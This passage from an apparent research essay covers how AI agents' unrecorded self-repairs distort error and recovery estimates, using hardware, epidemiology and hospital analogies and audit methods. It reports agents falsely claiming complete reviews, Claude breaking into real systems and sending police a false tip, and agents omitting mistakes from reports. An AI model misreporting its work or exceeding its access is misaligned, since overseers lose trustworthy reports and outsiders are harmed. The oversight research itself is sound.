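*Flash Reliability in Production* (Schroeder, Lagisetty and Merchant, 2016) reported a different result for flash drives. In six years of data from Google's data centres, the rate of corrupted bits, most of which the drives corrected, did not predict uncorrectable errors. The more expensive type of drive had far fewer corrupted bits than the standard type but showed no sign of being more reliable over a typical lifetime, so a buyer who chose drives by their rate of corrupted bits would have paid more with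 no evident gain in reliability.

The flash result is the best empirical support for looking only at outcomes, but it applies to drives that keep their error correction. In most drive models, correctable errors occurred on 61% to 90% of drive days. Without that correction, the raw error rate would have mattered a great deal. Repaired errors can therefore show what would happen without repair, even when they don't help predict failures under present conditions.

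The memory modules and the flash drives probably differ because their errors have different causes. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* attributes many of the memory errors to lasting physical defects. A defective part causes repeated small errors and can also cause a large one. By analogy, an agent's repaired errors should predict failures when both come from the same misunderstanding. An agent that often confuses time zones will eventually miss one of its mistakes, but one that mistypes commands and immediately sees an error message may never fail because of them.

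There is little evidence for agents, and it is closer to the flash result. In the Terminal-Bench runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, visible signs of error were about as common in successful runs as in failed ones. They compared only whether a run had any visible error, so failures could still be related to the number or type of errors.

Lasting defects also explain why memory errors cluster. Among modules with errors, the worst 20% produced over 94% of the errors. Affected modules averaged between 20,000 and 140,000 errors a year, while the median was between 42 and 167. *Memory Errors in Modern Systems*, a later field study, warns that counting errors instead of the underlying faults can lead to wrong conclusions about reliability.

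The same applies to agents. If one misread setting led B to send 300 wrong messages, its 400 errors had at most 101 separate causes, and correcting that misreading would remove three-quarters of them. The overseer also has much less evidence than 400 independent errors would provide. A useful record would group errors by cause and show how many runs each group affected.

Newer memory chips have made such records harder to obtain because they correct errors internally, so the rest of the computer receives data the chip has already corrected. Patel, Kim and colleagues (2019) found in *Understanding and Modeling On-Die Error Correction in Modern DRAM* that this undocumented hardware obscures the pattern of raw errors that engineers need to study. They developed a statistical method, error inference, to work out how the hidden correction operates and recover information about the underlying errors.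 Their later paper, *Bit-Exact ECC Recovery (BEER)*, explains that manufacturers treat the correction scheme as a trade secret, so customers cannot know exactly how it alters the reliability they observe.

The chip makers had a sensible reason to correct errors, since correction lets them sell memory that would otherwise be too unreliable. But a customer who sees only the errors left after correction cannot tell a good chip from a worse one with strong correction. A company that rents an agent may be in the same position if the supplier's scaffold retries calls without reporting the retries.

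Hidden correction can also make an error worse. *COMET* (Alam and Gupta) describes computers that correct memory errors twice, first inside the chip and then in the memory controller. The controller would safely detect a two-bit error, though it could not fix it. But the chip tries to correct the error first, and more than 45% of the time its attempt produces a three-bit error, which the controller can then miscorrect. An automatic retry can similarly make an error worse by sending a second payment.

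The comparison is limited because the codes in memory hardware are guaranteed to correct certain errors, such as any single wrong bit, while a language model may miss even a simple mistake it has caught before. An agent's behaviour can also change when its supplier releases a new version, unlike a memory module's. The hardware studies show that the relationship between repaired errors and failures can be positive or negative, so an overseer has to measure it for the specific agent.

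### Matching statistics to decisions

Each decision about autonomy alters different parts of the formula, so each calls for different evidence:

| Decision | What changes | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping approval prompts | Nobody stops an error before it takes effect | Errors in proposed actions, including those that people rejected or edited; failures by severity |
| Adding irreversible tools | Repairs that undo an action stop working | Raw error rate by severity; share of errors caught before they take effect |
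| Longer unattended runs | Errors have more time to spread | Failures per run; share of errors noticed; time until repair; clustering |
| A new domain | Both the errors and the signs of them may differ | New estimates of e, d and s for each kind of error |
| A new model version | The agent's behaviour may change on the same tasks | The same estimates, compared with the old version's |
| First release | There is no record of real use | Test estimates of e and r, with a margin for differences between tests and real use |

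When people approve an agent's actions, its failure rate partly depends on how many of its errors they catch. If a person rejects 50 wrong payments and the agent makes no other errors, the record will show no failures. The overseer should count those 50 as errors that the agent did not repair by itself. Rejected proposals are some of the best evidence about what would happen without approval prompts, although the agent might have corrected a few of them later.

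How much the approval prompts contributed depends on whether people paid attention to them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) proposes judging this by how long people take to approve actions and how often they edit or reject them. If the logs show that people approve almost everything by reflex, the draft gives the agent the same autonomy rating as one that works without approval for each action. In that case, removing the prompts would change less than it appears to, and the past failure rate would be a better guide to the future one.

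Even a low failure rate per action can make a failure likely over a long unattended run. If 0.2% of consequential actions fail, and failures are independent, a run of 100 such actions has an 18% chance of at least one failure, and a run of 1,000 has an 86% chance. If failures cluster at the same average rate, fewer runs will go wrong, but those that do will contain more failures. An overseer who plans to check only at the end needs to know which pattern applies.

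A new domain can reduce an agent's ability to notice errors. Software errors often produce an error message, but a legal summary that omits an important exception produces none. The recovery rate measured in software would then overestimate recovery in legal work, even if the agent made no more errors there. A new model version raises a similar problem in familiar work. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an update can change an agent's reliability in ways that accuracy does not measure.

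First release is the hardest case because all the evidence comes from tests. Google's flash drives show that tests can mislead. Nearly 60% of one model's drives developed uncorrectable errors in use, but in accelerated tests, none of six drives did so before passing three times its rated wear limit. Most laboratory studies by other researchers erred the other way, reporting higher raw error rates than Schroeder and colleagues found in use. A developer therefore cannot assume that tests are harsher than real use.

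### Which repairs are worth counting

An overseer who counted every failed command would collect a large number and learn little from it. A better rule is to ask whether the error would have mattered without the repair, either under the agent's present permissions or under the ones it might receive. That gives three kinds of repair to count:

- The error changed something outside the agent's scratch work, and the agent or scaffold later reversed it.
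- The agent was about to make such a change and corrected it in time.
- The error was harmless only because the agent was working in a disposable copy or lacked a permission that the overseer is considering.

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder in a test copy and restores it a moment later. The incident hardly matters if the agent will keep working in test copies, but it is one of the most important events in the log if the overseer is considering giving the agent access to customer files. These near misses need a separate total because the raw error rate counts errors per consequential action, and work in a test copy includes no consequential actions.

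Under this rule, an overseer can ignore searches with no results, tests that the agent expected to fail, and retries of a call that only reads data. A simple count of these repairs may help with debugging, but it provides little evidence about the damage an agent could do. The rule answers much of the objection that counting errors penalizes agents for normal work.

The scale of actions in the finance draft could help make the rule consistent. Hsu and colleagues list 12 classes of action, mostly in order of how hard they are to reverse. Reading and drafting are at the harmless end. Updating an internal record is reversible, contacting a customer is hard to reverse, and releasing a wire transfer is irreversible. An overseer might count repaired errors in internal updates and anything higher on the scale, and investigate each one that involved a transfer.

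Some cases will still need judgement. A draft email does harm only if a hurried employee sends it, and reading the wrong file does harm only if the file contains private data. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question how often different reviewers would classify an agent's actions the same way.

### What current reliability measures capture

Neither of two recent attempts to measure agent reliability clearly separates clean runs from repaired ones. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton evaluated 15 models with 12 metrics on GAIA, a set of research and reasoning questions, and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. The metrics cover consistency between runs, robustness to disturbances, the accuracy of the agent's own confidence, and safety. They found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily.

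None of the 12 metrics is a raw error rate or a recovery rate. τ-bench judges success by comparing the final database with the correct one. An agent that edits the wrong booking and then restores it can therefore pass, just like one that never touched that booking. The paper acknowledges that an agent may reach a correct outcome by an unsafe route.

The consistency metrics can detect repairs indirectly, because an agent that makes and fixes an error in only one of two runs will take different steps in each. But the steps will also differ if the agent does the same work correctly in a different order, and an agent that makes and repairs the same error in the same way every time will look consistent.

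Fault robustness may reflect little of an agent's own recovery, although it sounds closer to a recovery rate. It divides the agent's accuracy when tools sometimes fail by its accuracy under normal conditions. The test introduces a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, in 20% of calls. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself then retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%. If the code ran as written, the retries fixed about nine in ten faults before the agent saw them and left the agent a fault to handle in only about 2% of calls.

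That weakens the paper's conclusion that models handle technical failures gracefully. It may also help explain why the scores are so similar. In the results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, fault robustness ranges only from 0.81 to 1.00. The least accurate agent, which completed 16.7% of its tasks, scored a perfect 1.00 because the metric compares each agent only with itself.

The safety metrics come closest to counting repaired errors. A language model checks each complete run for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount, and could record a violation even if the agent later corrected the refund. But the main score is the share of runs without a violation, so a run with one wrong refund counts the same as a run with ten, and the score may not show whether the agent repaired an error.

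A second prompt has the model list every error and its severity, and mention if the agent recovered. Researchers could use those answers to estimate both e and r for the errors the model finds, but the published metrics use only the severity. Rabanser and colleagues also exclude the average time to repair, which they regard as a property of the computing infrastructure. But when an agent fixes its own mistakes, the repair time depends partly on the agent's behaviour.

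Hsu and colleagues propose a document called an Agent Reliability Profile for each agent that a financial institution uses. It states how much autonomy the agent has, where it may work, which actions it may take and what controls apply to it. It also lists minimum conditions that the agent must meet however well it performs on average. Adding a more consequential class of action, moving to a new domain or changing the model in a way that could affect its behaviour would ordinarily invalidate the profile.

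The draft recommends that test reports include the frequency and severity of errors, the success of recovery and the "time to safety". An institution that reported error frequency and recovery success could distinguish A from B. Hsu and colleagues attribute these measures to Rabanser and colleagues, but the latter's 12 metrics include neither recovery success nor time to safety. The draft gives no formula for either, so two banks could define an error differently and publish recovery rates that can't be compared.

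The minimum conditions also treat repairs unevenly. In the draft's example of a coding agent, one condition forbids any attempted catastrophic action, so an attempt would count even if a control blocked it. Another forbids "unrecoverable tool-state failures", so an agent could break its tools repeatedly and still meet the condition if it recovered every time. The lowest of the draft's three levels of assurance involves no testing, only the institution's own documents and settings, so a profile at that level would contain no measured error or recovery rate.

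## How missing repairs distort the estimates

An overseer who has picked the right statistics still has to calculate them from the record. When the record leaves out repairs, the raw error rate and the recovery rate both come out too low, but the failure rate can still be correct.

To see why, suppose the record contains every failure but only a share q of the repairs, where q is the capture rate. (Real records also miss failures that nobody notices, which makes the recorded failure rate too low as well.) An agent with raw error rate e and recovery rate r produces failures at a rate of e(1 − r) and repairs at a rate of er. The recorded error rate is therefore:

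e(1 − r) + qer

The recorded recovery rate is the recorded repairs divided by all the recorded errors. Both contain e, which cancels:

qr ÷ (qr + 1 − r)

Agent B, from the earlier example, made 400 errors in 10,000 consequential actions and repaired 380 of them. If q is 10%, the record contains 38 repairs and 20 failures. The overseer counts 58 errors instead of 400 and calculates a recovery rate of 66% instead of 95%. The calculated failure rate, 0.2%, is still correct.

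The 10% is only an illustration. Other values give these results for B:

| Capture rate | Recorded errors | Recorded recovery rate | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 95% | 20 |
| 50% | 210 | 90% | 20 |
| 20% | 96 | 79% | 20 |
| 10% | 58 | 66% | 20 |
| 0% | 20 | 0% | 20 |

The last row is also the record of agent A, which made 20 errors and repaired none. If none of B's repairs are recorded, the overseer cannot tell the two agents apart.

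The ratio of the recorded error rate to the true one is 1 − r(1 − q). For A, which repairs nothing, the ratio is 1, so A's record is accurate at any capture rate. For B at q = 10% it is 0.145, so the overseer sees about one error in seven. The distortion is greatest for agents that repair the largest share of their own errors.

### Predictions for new conditions

The gap does little harm while B keeps its present tools and permissions, because the overseer can rely on the failure rate. This holds even if B's workload doubles. B would then make 800 errors and fail 40 times. An overseer with the incomplete record would expect 116 errors, assume that B repairs 66% of them, and also predict 40 failures. The estimated error rate is too low and the estimated share of unrepaired errors is too high by the same factor, so the two mistakes cancel out.

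The distortions in the estimated error rate and repair rate stop cancelling out when the overseer changes one rate and keeps the other. Suppose B makes 400 errors in 10,000 actions, and new permissions leave it able to repair only half of them. It would then fail 200 times. The overseer, who knows of only 58 errors, predicts 29 failures. If the organisation tolerates failures in 0.5% of actions, or 50 in this case, B would appear to be within the limit but would actually exceed it fourfold.

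The same record can also make B look worse than it is. The unreliable new tool from the earlier example would add 100 errors but only five failures. An overseer who expected those errors but relied on the recorded 66% recovery rate would predict about 34 more failures and might refuse a change that B could handle. B makes many errors and repairs them well, but its record suggests that it makes few and repairs them poorly.

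Epidemiologists faced the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, explain that official figures missed untested infected people, so reported infection rates were too low. If the death count was accurate, the share of infected people who died therefore looked too high. In March 2020 the head of the World Health Organization said that about 3.4% of reported cases had died, which they argue was an upper limit on the true fatality rate. Deaths correspond to an agent's failures, and unrecorded mild infections to its unrecorded repairs.

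The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, uses the term "wishful extrapolation" for predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can defend. The overseer who predicts 29 failures has assumed that the record includes all of B's errors. That assumption made no difference to the failure rate under the old permissions, so nothing in B's past performance would have exposed it.

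### Why the record cannot reveal its own gaps

An overseer who knew that q was 10% could divide the 38 recorded repairs by 0.1 and get the correct total of 380. But the record does not contain q. The 38 repairs could be all the repairs made, a tenth of 380 or a hundredth of 3,800. The record would be the same in each case, but e and r would differ.

Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and it affects any count that depends on people reporting events. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) studies the problem in public health, where official counts of injuries and diseases are often incomplete. The average reported count is the true rate multiplied by the probability that an event is reported. A low count can therefore mean few events that people usually report or many that they rarely report, and complete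 reporting is always consistent with the data. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) also concludes that an analyst cannot separate the true rate from the reporting probability without some completely reported observations. For an agent, these would be runs in which the overseer had found every repair.

A longer record of the same kind would not help. If B took a million actions at the same rates, the overseer would count 2,000 failures and 3,800 repairs. The estimate of the failure rate would be very precise, but the estimate of the raw error rate would be as wrong as before. Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which only better data can reduce.

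Patterns in the record may not show whether an agent makes more errors or reports more of its repairs. If long runs contain more recorded repairs, the agent may be making more errors in them, or it may be writing fuller reports afterwards. An analyst can sometimes separate the error rate from the reporting rate by finding one factor that affects only errors and another that affects only reporting. Even with such factors, the estimates can still be poor. Brennan and colleagues simulated this case with 50 observations at a time. Their 95% interval for the second factor's effect on reporting always included zero, however strong the true effect was, so they could not tell whether the factor increased or decreased reporting.

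Manski objects to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. He knows of no good reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more often true, and he points out that their defenders rarely ask whether choosing them leads to good decisions. For B, the simplest explanation takes the record at face value and sets q at 100%, which also makes the new permissions look safest.

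Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, apply the same reasoning to the approval of AI agents. They consider a safe situation and a harmful one that produce the same record but require opposite decisions. Any rule that uses only the record must treat both alike. A rule that always decides will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations, and one that declines to decide in 20% of cases will still be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of them. Agents A and B at q = 0 are such a pair, since it may be safe to give A tools whose effects nobody can undo, but not B.

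Behera and Payal demonstrated the result with 272 pairs of simulated deployments. Each pair had one safe and one harmful deployment, designed to have identical records, so all nine decision rules they tried gave the same answers for both. The experiment confirms the logic but does not show how often real records are this ambiguous. An overseer can avoid the problem by waiting for more evidence before deciding.

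### Whether repairs go missing at random

Even if an overseer knew that the record contained a tenth of B's repairs, it would matter which tenth. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to go missing. Statisticians now distinguish three cases based on his work, which the textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains. Applied to an agent's repairs, they are:

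- **Missing completely at random.** Every repair has the same chance of reaching the record. This might happen if a storage fault deleted 90% of log entries regardless of their content.
- **Missing at random.** The chance depends only on something the overseer can see, such as which tool the agent was using.
- **Missing not at random.** The chance depends on something the overseer cannot see, such as how much damage an unrecorded error could have done.

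The second name, "missing at random", is confusing because repairs missing in this way can still leave a lopsided record. Suppose 80 of B's 380 repairs involved messages to customers and 300 involved internal files. B recorded 26 of the message repairs and 12 of the file repairs in its work reports. Messages therefore account for about two-thirds of the recorded repairs but only about a fifth of all repairs. An overseer who knew the capture rate for each type, 32.5% for messages and 4% for files, could correct both counts.

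This kind of correction fails when the kind of repair affects whether it is recorded. Suppose 20 of the 380 repairs stopped private data from reaching the wrong customer, and B's reports mention only minor repairs. Dividing the 38 recorded repairs by 10% gives the right total, but with no serious repairs in the record to scale up, the overseer would conclude that all 380 were minor.

Missing repairs are harder to handle than skipped survey questions, because an unrecorded repair usually leaves no blank for the researcher to count. Even repairs that go missing completely at random therefore make the error count too low. They also bias the recovery rate downward, because the record keeps every failure but loses some repairs. Whether an error appears in the record then depends on whether the agent repaired it, which is what the recovery rate measures.

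The evidence on how agents' reports lose information is mixed. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, reports were only slightly less complete when the developer later changed the code. There was also almost no correlation (−0.006) between how well a language model could reconstruct the log from a report and how far the agent had departed from its plan. These results suggest that the amount of missing information depends little on how the work went.

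Two findings suggest that whether a repair goes missing may depend on what it contains. In one study, the reports tended to revert to abandoned plans, and in Xu and colleagues' study, readers lost the most information about failures. Neither study examined repairs separately.

The direction of the bias is also uncertain. An agent that tends to leave out embarrassing mistakes would make its repairs look more trivial than they are. A scaffold that silently retries dropped connections would make repairs look more serious than they are, because many harmless ones would go unrecorded.

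Manski considers the missing-at-random assumption rarely credible for passively observed data. Scientists broadly accept it only in an ideal randomised experiment, where chance alone determines what the researcher sees. An overseer can come closest to this by choosing at random which runs to examine in full.

Waiting for more evidence still requires such assumptions. Behera and Payal also designed a monitor that decides based on harm observed after an agent's update. It assumes that outcomes are missing for reasons unrelated to harm, and it cannot detect when this is false. Even when its assumptions hold, it could be slow. They tested it in 18 combinations of safety margin, size of the affected group and share of outcomes observed, and it reliably separated safe from harmful updates within 20,000 observations in only four.

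### Worst-case bounds

Manski's alternative is to begin with no assumptions about the missing data and report the full range of answers that the record allows. For a yes-or-no question, the analyst fills in every missing answer first with "no" and then with "yes". The share of "yes" answers in the whole population must lie between the two results:

(share of "yes" among observed answers) × (share observed) ≤ true share ≤ the same product + (share missing)

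The range is therefore as wide as the share of missing answers. The overseer knows that 58 of B's 10,000 actions involved errors, but any of the other 9,942 might have involved an error that B repaired without recording it. If each action can involve at most one error, B made between 58 and 10,000 errors. With permissions that let it repair half of its errors, B would fail between 29 and 5,000 times.

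That range is certain to contain the truth but is too wide to use. The overseer can narrow it by assuming something about the capture rate:

| Assumption about q | Errors | Recovery rate | Failures if B can repair half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 to 10,000 | 66% to 99.8% | 29 to 5,000 |
| At least 1% | 58 to 3,820 | 66% to 99.5% | 29 to 1,910 |
| At least 5% | 58 to 780 | 66% to 97% | 29 to 390 |
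| Between 5% and 20% | 210 to 780 | 90% to 97% | 105 to 390 |
| Exactly 10% | 400 | 95% | 200 |

Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", conclusions become less credible as their assumptions become stronger. The last row gives a single answer, but relying on it requires justifying an exact value for q.

A range for q is often enough for a decision. If the limit is 50 failures, an overseer who is confident that q is between 5% and 20% can refuse the new permissions, because even the best case is 105 failures. The overseer can also work backwards from the limit. B would stay within it only if it had made at most 100 errors, and therefore at most 80 repairs. The record contains 38 repairs, so q would have to be at least 47.5%. Judging whether q reaches that level is much easier than estimating it exactly.

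These figures treat q as the exact share of B's repairs that were recorded. If each repair instead has a 10% chance of being recorded, the number recorded will vary randomly, typically between about 27 and 49 when the true total is 380. An overseer who divided that number by 10% would estimate between about 270 and 490 repairs, so the ranges in the table should be somewhat wider.

Manski and Molinari used the same approach for COVID-19. By April 6, 2020, fewer than 2% of people in Illinois, New York and Italy had taken a test. Without assumptions about the untested, the possible infection rates in each place spanned more than 98 percentage points. The two economists then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, since doctors mostly tested people with symptoms or known contacts. They also assumed that between 10% and 40% of people with a negative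 result were infected.

With those assumptions, Italy's infection rate was between 0.3% and 51%. This range is still very wide, but it was enough to correct the fatality rate. At most 8.6% of infected Italians had died, compared with 12.5% of confirmed cases.

An overseer might make a similar assumption when a company keeps full logs only for runs that users complained about. If errors were no more common in the other runs, the error rate in the logged runs would be an upper limit for all runs. But this assumption is less convincing than the one about COVID-19 tests, because users complain about failures they can see, and a run with dozens of silent repairs may have no visible failures.

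### False improvements and unfair comparisons

Agents, or two versions of the same agent, can appear to differ because their capture rates differ. Suppose B's record captured half of its repairs last quarter and showed 210 errors. A scaffold update then begins to retry failed calls without recording them, so the capture rate falls to 10% and this quarter's record shows 58 errors. A manager who compares the two figures sees a 72% improvement, although B behaved as before.

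If B had made 72% fewer errors and recovered from the same share of them, its failures would have fallen from 20 to about six. They stayed at 20, which should make the manager suspicious. This doesn't prove that the record changed, because the new record would look the same if the capture rate had stayed at 50% while B's errors fell to 96 and its recovery rate fell to 79%. If its permissions let it repair half of its errors, that version of B would fail 48 times instead of 200.

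Missing repairs can also distort a comparison between two agents. Suppose agent C makes 200 errors, half as many as B, and repairs 180 of them. C has the same 20 failures as B but reports 90% of its repairs, so its record shows 182 errors, while B's shows 58. An overseer who trusts the records would give B the wider permissions. But if each agent could repair only half of its errors, B would fail 200 times and C 100 times, whereas halving the recorded errors would predict 29 and 91 failures.

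Something similar happens with unfinished work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service. They used the tool calls to check whether each agent had seen at least one distinctive line from every file. If it had not, a language model judged whether the agent's final response admitted that the review was incomplete. Three of the 12 models show how misleading the admissions would be as a measure of incomplete work:

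| Model | Incomplete reviews out of 100 | Admitted as incomplete | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 5% |

Opus 5 left about a quarter fewer reviews incomplete than GPT-5.6-terra, but an overseer who relied on the agents' own accounts would think it left about three times as many. Opus 5 also gave false accounts, claiming a full review in the 36 incomplete cases it did not disclose.

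These agents never corrected their omissions, so the comparison with repairs is loose. Smyth and colleagues also told the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews, so agents might admit fewer omissions to ordinary users. Each company's models ran in that company's own software, which may partly explain the differences between models. Still, the share of omissions admitted varied eightfold among models doing the same tasks, which is more than enough to reverse a ranking.

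### Recorded drug errors in eight hospital units

A well-known example of the same confusion among people comes from hospitals. In a 1996 study, the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson found more drug errors in hospital units with better leadership and teamwork, though she had expected fewer, according to *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's detailed summary of her paper.

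The study covered eight randomly selected units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts each day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They counted preventable harm and errors that could have caused harm. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit.

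Units whose members rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had higher recorded error rates (a correlation of 0.74), as did units whose members rated their unit's performance more highly (0.76). Interceptions, in which staff caught an error in time, followed the same pattern and are the study's closest equivalent to an agent's self-repairs.

Edmondson concluded that the recorded rate reflected both the errors staff made and their willingness to report them. To test this, she separated the errors by how the investigators had learned of them. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated at 0.79 with the manager's coaching. For errors that also appeared in the chart review, which depended less on staff coming forward, the correlation was 0.31. Harm that did not involve human error was unrelated to the characteristics of the unit.

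A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or survey results, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the recorded error rates, with one unit clearly out of place. The manager of the most open unit thought it essential not to punish people for mistakes. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had harmed a patient felt that her manager was putting her "on trial". Edmondson found that adjusting for the severity of patients' illness, which might have been greater in the better units, did not weaken the pattern.

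With only eight units, a true correlation anywhere from close to zero to above 0.9 could produce a result of 0.74, and the difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report correlated with the error rate at 0.55, which was not statistically significant. Psych Safety quotes Edmondson's warning that in her data "actual errors are confounded inextricably with detected errors". She could show that the open units' higher recorded rates were poor evidence that they made more errors, but not that they made fewer.

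Other researchers have taken the more usual view that fewer reported errors indicate safer care. Vogus and Sutcliffe, in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, found that nursing units with better safety practices reported fewer medication errors when they also had trusted leaders or standard plans of care. Those units may have been safer, but units that leave errors unreported would also have low counts, so each study needs evidence from outside the reports to support its interpretation.

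Overseers of AI agents could compare the agents' work reports with logs that the agents do not write, much as Edmondson compared voluntary reports with chart reviews. If one agent appears to make more errors than another in the reports but not in the logs, the agents probably differ in what they report.

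## Auditing logs to estimate the missing repairs

An overseer can estimate the capture rate by choosing runs at random, finding the repairs in their logs and checking how many of those repairs appear in the record. For example, Agent B's overseer knows that B took 10,000 consequential actions, that 20 errors became failures and that the record contains 38 repairs, but does not know that B made 380. The audit covers 1,000 of the actions.

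### Defining an error

The reviewers need written definitions of a consequential action and of an error worth counting before anyone opens a log. For B, a consequential action might be any message sent or any change to a shared file, and an error might count only if it would have mattered had B not repaired it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with a broad question, reading example logs, and narrowing the question to a set of conditions that a reader can apply.

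The definition should also settle where one repair ends and the next begins. If B puts the same wrong date in three messages and corrects them all, one reviewer may list one repair and another may list three. Such disagreements can be large. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked errors in the same texts. In one comparison their marks had an F1 score of 0.20 under a strict matching rule and 0.34 under a looser one. (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 means perfect agreement.)

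An auditor who relies on a benchmark's reference answers can blame agents for many errors they did not make. Kirgis and colleagues studied logs from τ-bench's airline tasks and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including ambiguous instructions and reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

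### Choosing the runs

A sample can only represent the runs it was drawn from. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) leaves out incomplete runs in its worked example, which checks a benchmark for refusals. A repair audit should keep the runs that crashed or timed out, because an agent may make and repair many errors before it gets stuck.

Incomplete lists have affected real reviews. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. That scan missed a separate batch of transcripts, and a wider one found a fourth incident. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company's October 2026 review of unintended model actions added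 another incident to the known record. During a test on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

The overseer draws runs at random from a complete list but gives risky ones a higher chance of selection. Otherwise, the sample could miss the most important repairs. If 20 of B's repairs stopped private data from reaching the wrong customer, a random tenth of its actions would have a 12% chance of including none of them.

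The overseer then has to undo the extra weight when calculating totals. Suppose 1,000 of B's actions were messages and 9,000 were file changes, and the reviewers found every repair in a sample that favoured messages:

| | Messages | File changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Actions sampled | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Repairs found | 32 | 20 | 52 |
| Actions represented by each sampled action | 2.5 | 15 | |
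| Estimated repairs | 80 | 300 | 380 |

Scaling up the 52 repairs without the weights would give 520 instead of 380. Omitting the weights would also distort the capture rate. If ten of the message repairs and one of the file repairs appeared in B's reports, the rate would be 21% without the weights and 10.5% with them. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) gives a similar warning about 500 translated items that its author checked by hand. The set overrepresented some kinds of item by design, so its error rate does not estimate the rate in the full collection.

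### Reading the logs and matching the repairs

Two reviewers read the full logs separately, without the agent's work reports. A reviewer who had read a report would look for the repairs it mentioned and find them more easily than the others, which would make the capture rate look too high. The log usually includes the agent's final message, so someone else has to remove it first. Dubois and colleagues also advise putting the samples in random order, since a reviewer's judgement of one sample can depend on the samples they read before it.

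For each repair, the reviewers note the wrong action, the action that corrected it, what the error affected and how long it lasted. They then compare their lists to see which entries describe the same repair.

Someone compares the combined list with the overseer's record only after that step. The comparison needs a rule for counting vague statements such as "fixed a few issues along the way". The simplest is to calculate two rates, one counting any mention of a repair and the other counting only mentions that let the reader identify what went wrong. The comparison should also look for repairs that a report describes but neither reviewer listed. In those cases, either the report is false or both reviewers missed something in the log.

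### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Suppose B's 1,000 actions are a simple random sample. The first reviewer finds 30 repairs and the second finds 19, with 15 on both lists. Together they find 34 different repairs, but there may be others that both missed.

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to deal with this problem when they count animals that they cannot all catch. They tag the animals in a first catch, release them, and count how many animals in a second catch have tags. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that the method was introduced to software inspection in 1992 to estimate how many faults the inspectors had not found.

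For B, the second reviewer found 15 of the first reviewer's 30 repairs, or half. If that reviewer also found half of all the repairs, then the 19 on the second list are half of the total, which must be 38:

estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ repairs on both lists = (30 × 19) ÷ 15 = 38

The reviewers have therefore probably missed about four repairs. If four of the 38 repairs appear in B's reports, the capture rate is 4 ÷ 38, or about 10%.

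Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) point out in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* that most studies of the method in software had focused on single estimates, although intervals give more information. A standard approximation puts B's total repairs between 34, the number already found, and 43. The capture rate is less certain, at roughly 4% to 24%, because only four repairs were recorded. That range is still precise enough to decide on B's wider permissions, because B could stay within its limit of 50 failures only if the capture rate were at least 47.5%.

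The overseer can narrow the range by using the whole record. Based on 38 repairs in 1,000 actions, the estimate for all 10,000 is 380, with a range of about 250 to 510 after allowing for chance in both the sampling and the reading. The full record contains 38 repairs, so the capture rate is about 7% to 15%. If the new permissions let B repair only half of its errors, it would fail 135 to 265 times.

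These ranges assume that errors occur independently. If a few runs contain most of the errors, 1,000 actions provide much less evidence, and the overseer should calculate the ranges from the variation between runs.

The matching rule also affects the estimate. If the reviewers describe three of the repairs they both found so differently that nobody recognises them as the same, the overlap falls from 15 to 12 and the estimated total rises from 38 to about 48.

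### Shared blind spots and planted errors

The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all repairs are equally easy to find. Suppose that 20 of the 38 repairs are obvious and 18 are obscure, and that each reviewer finds 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the obscure ones. Each would find about 22, with about 17 on both lists because both reviewers find most of the obvious repairs. The formula would then give a total of about 28 instead of 38.

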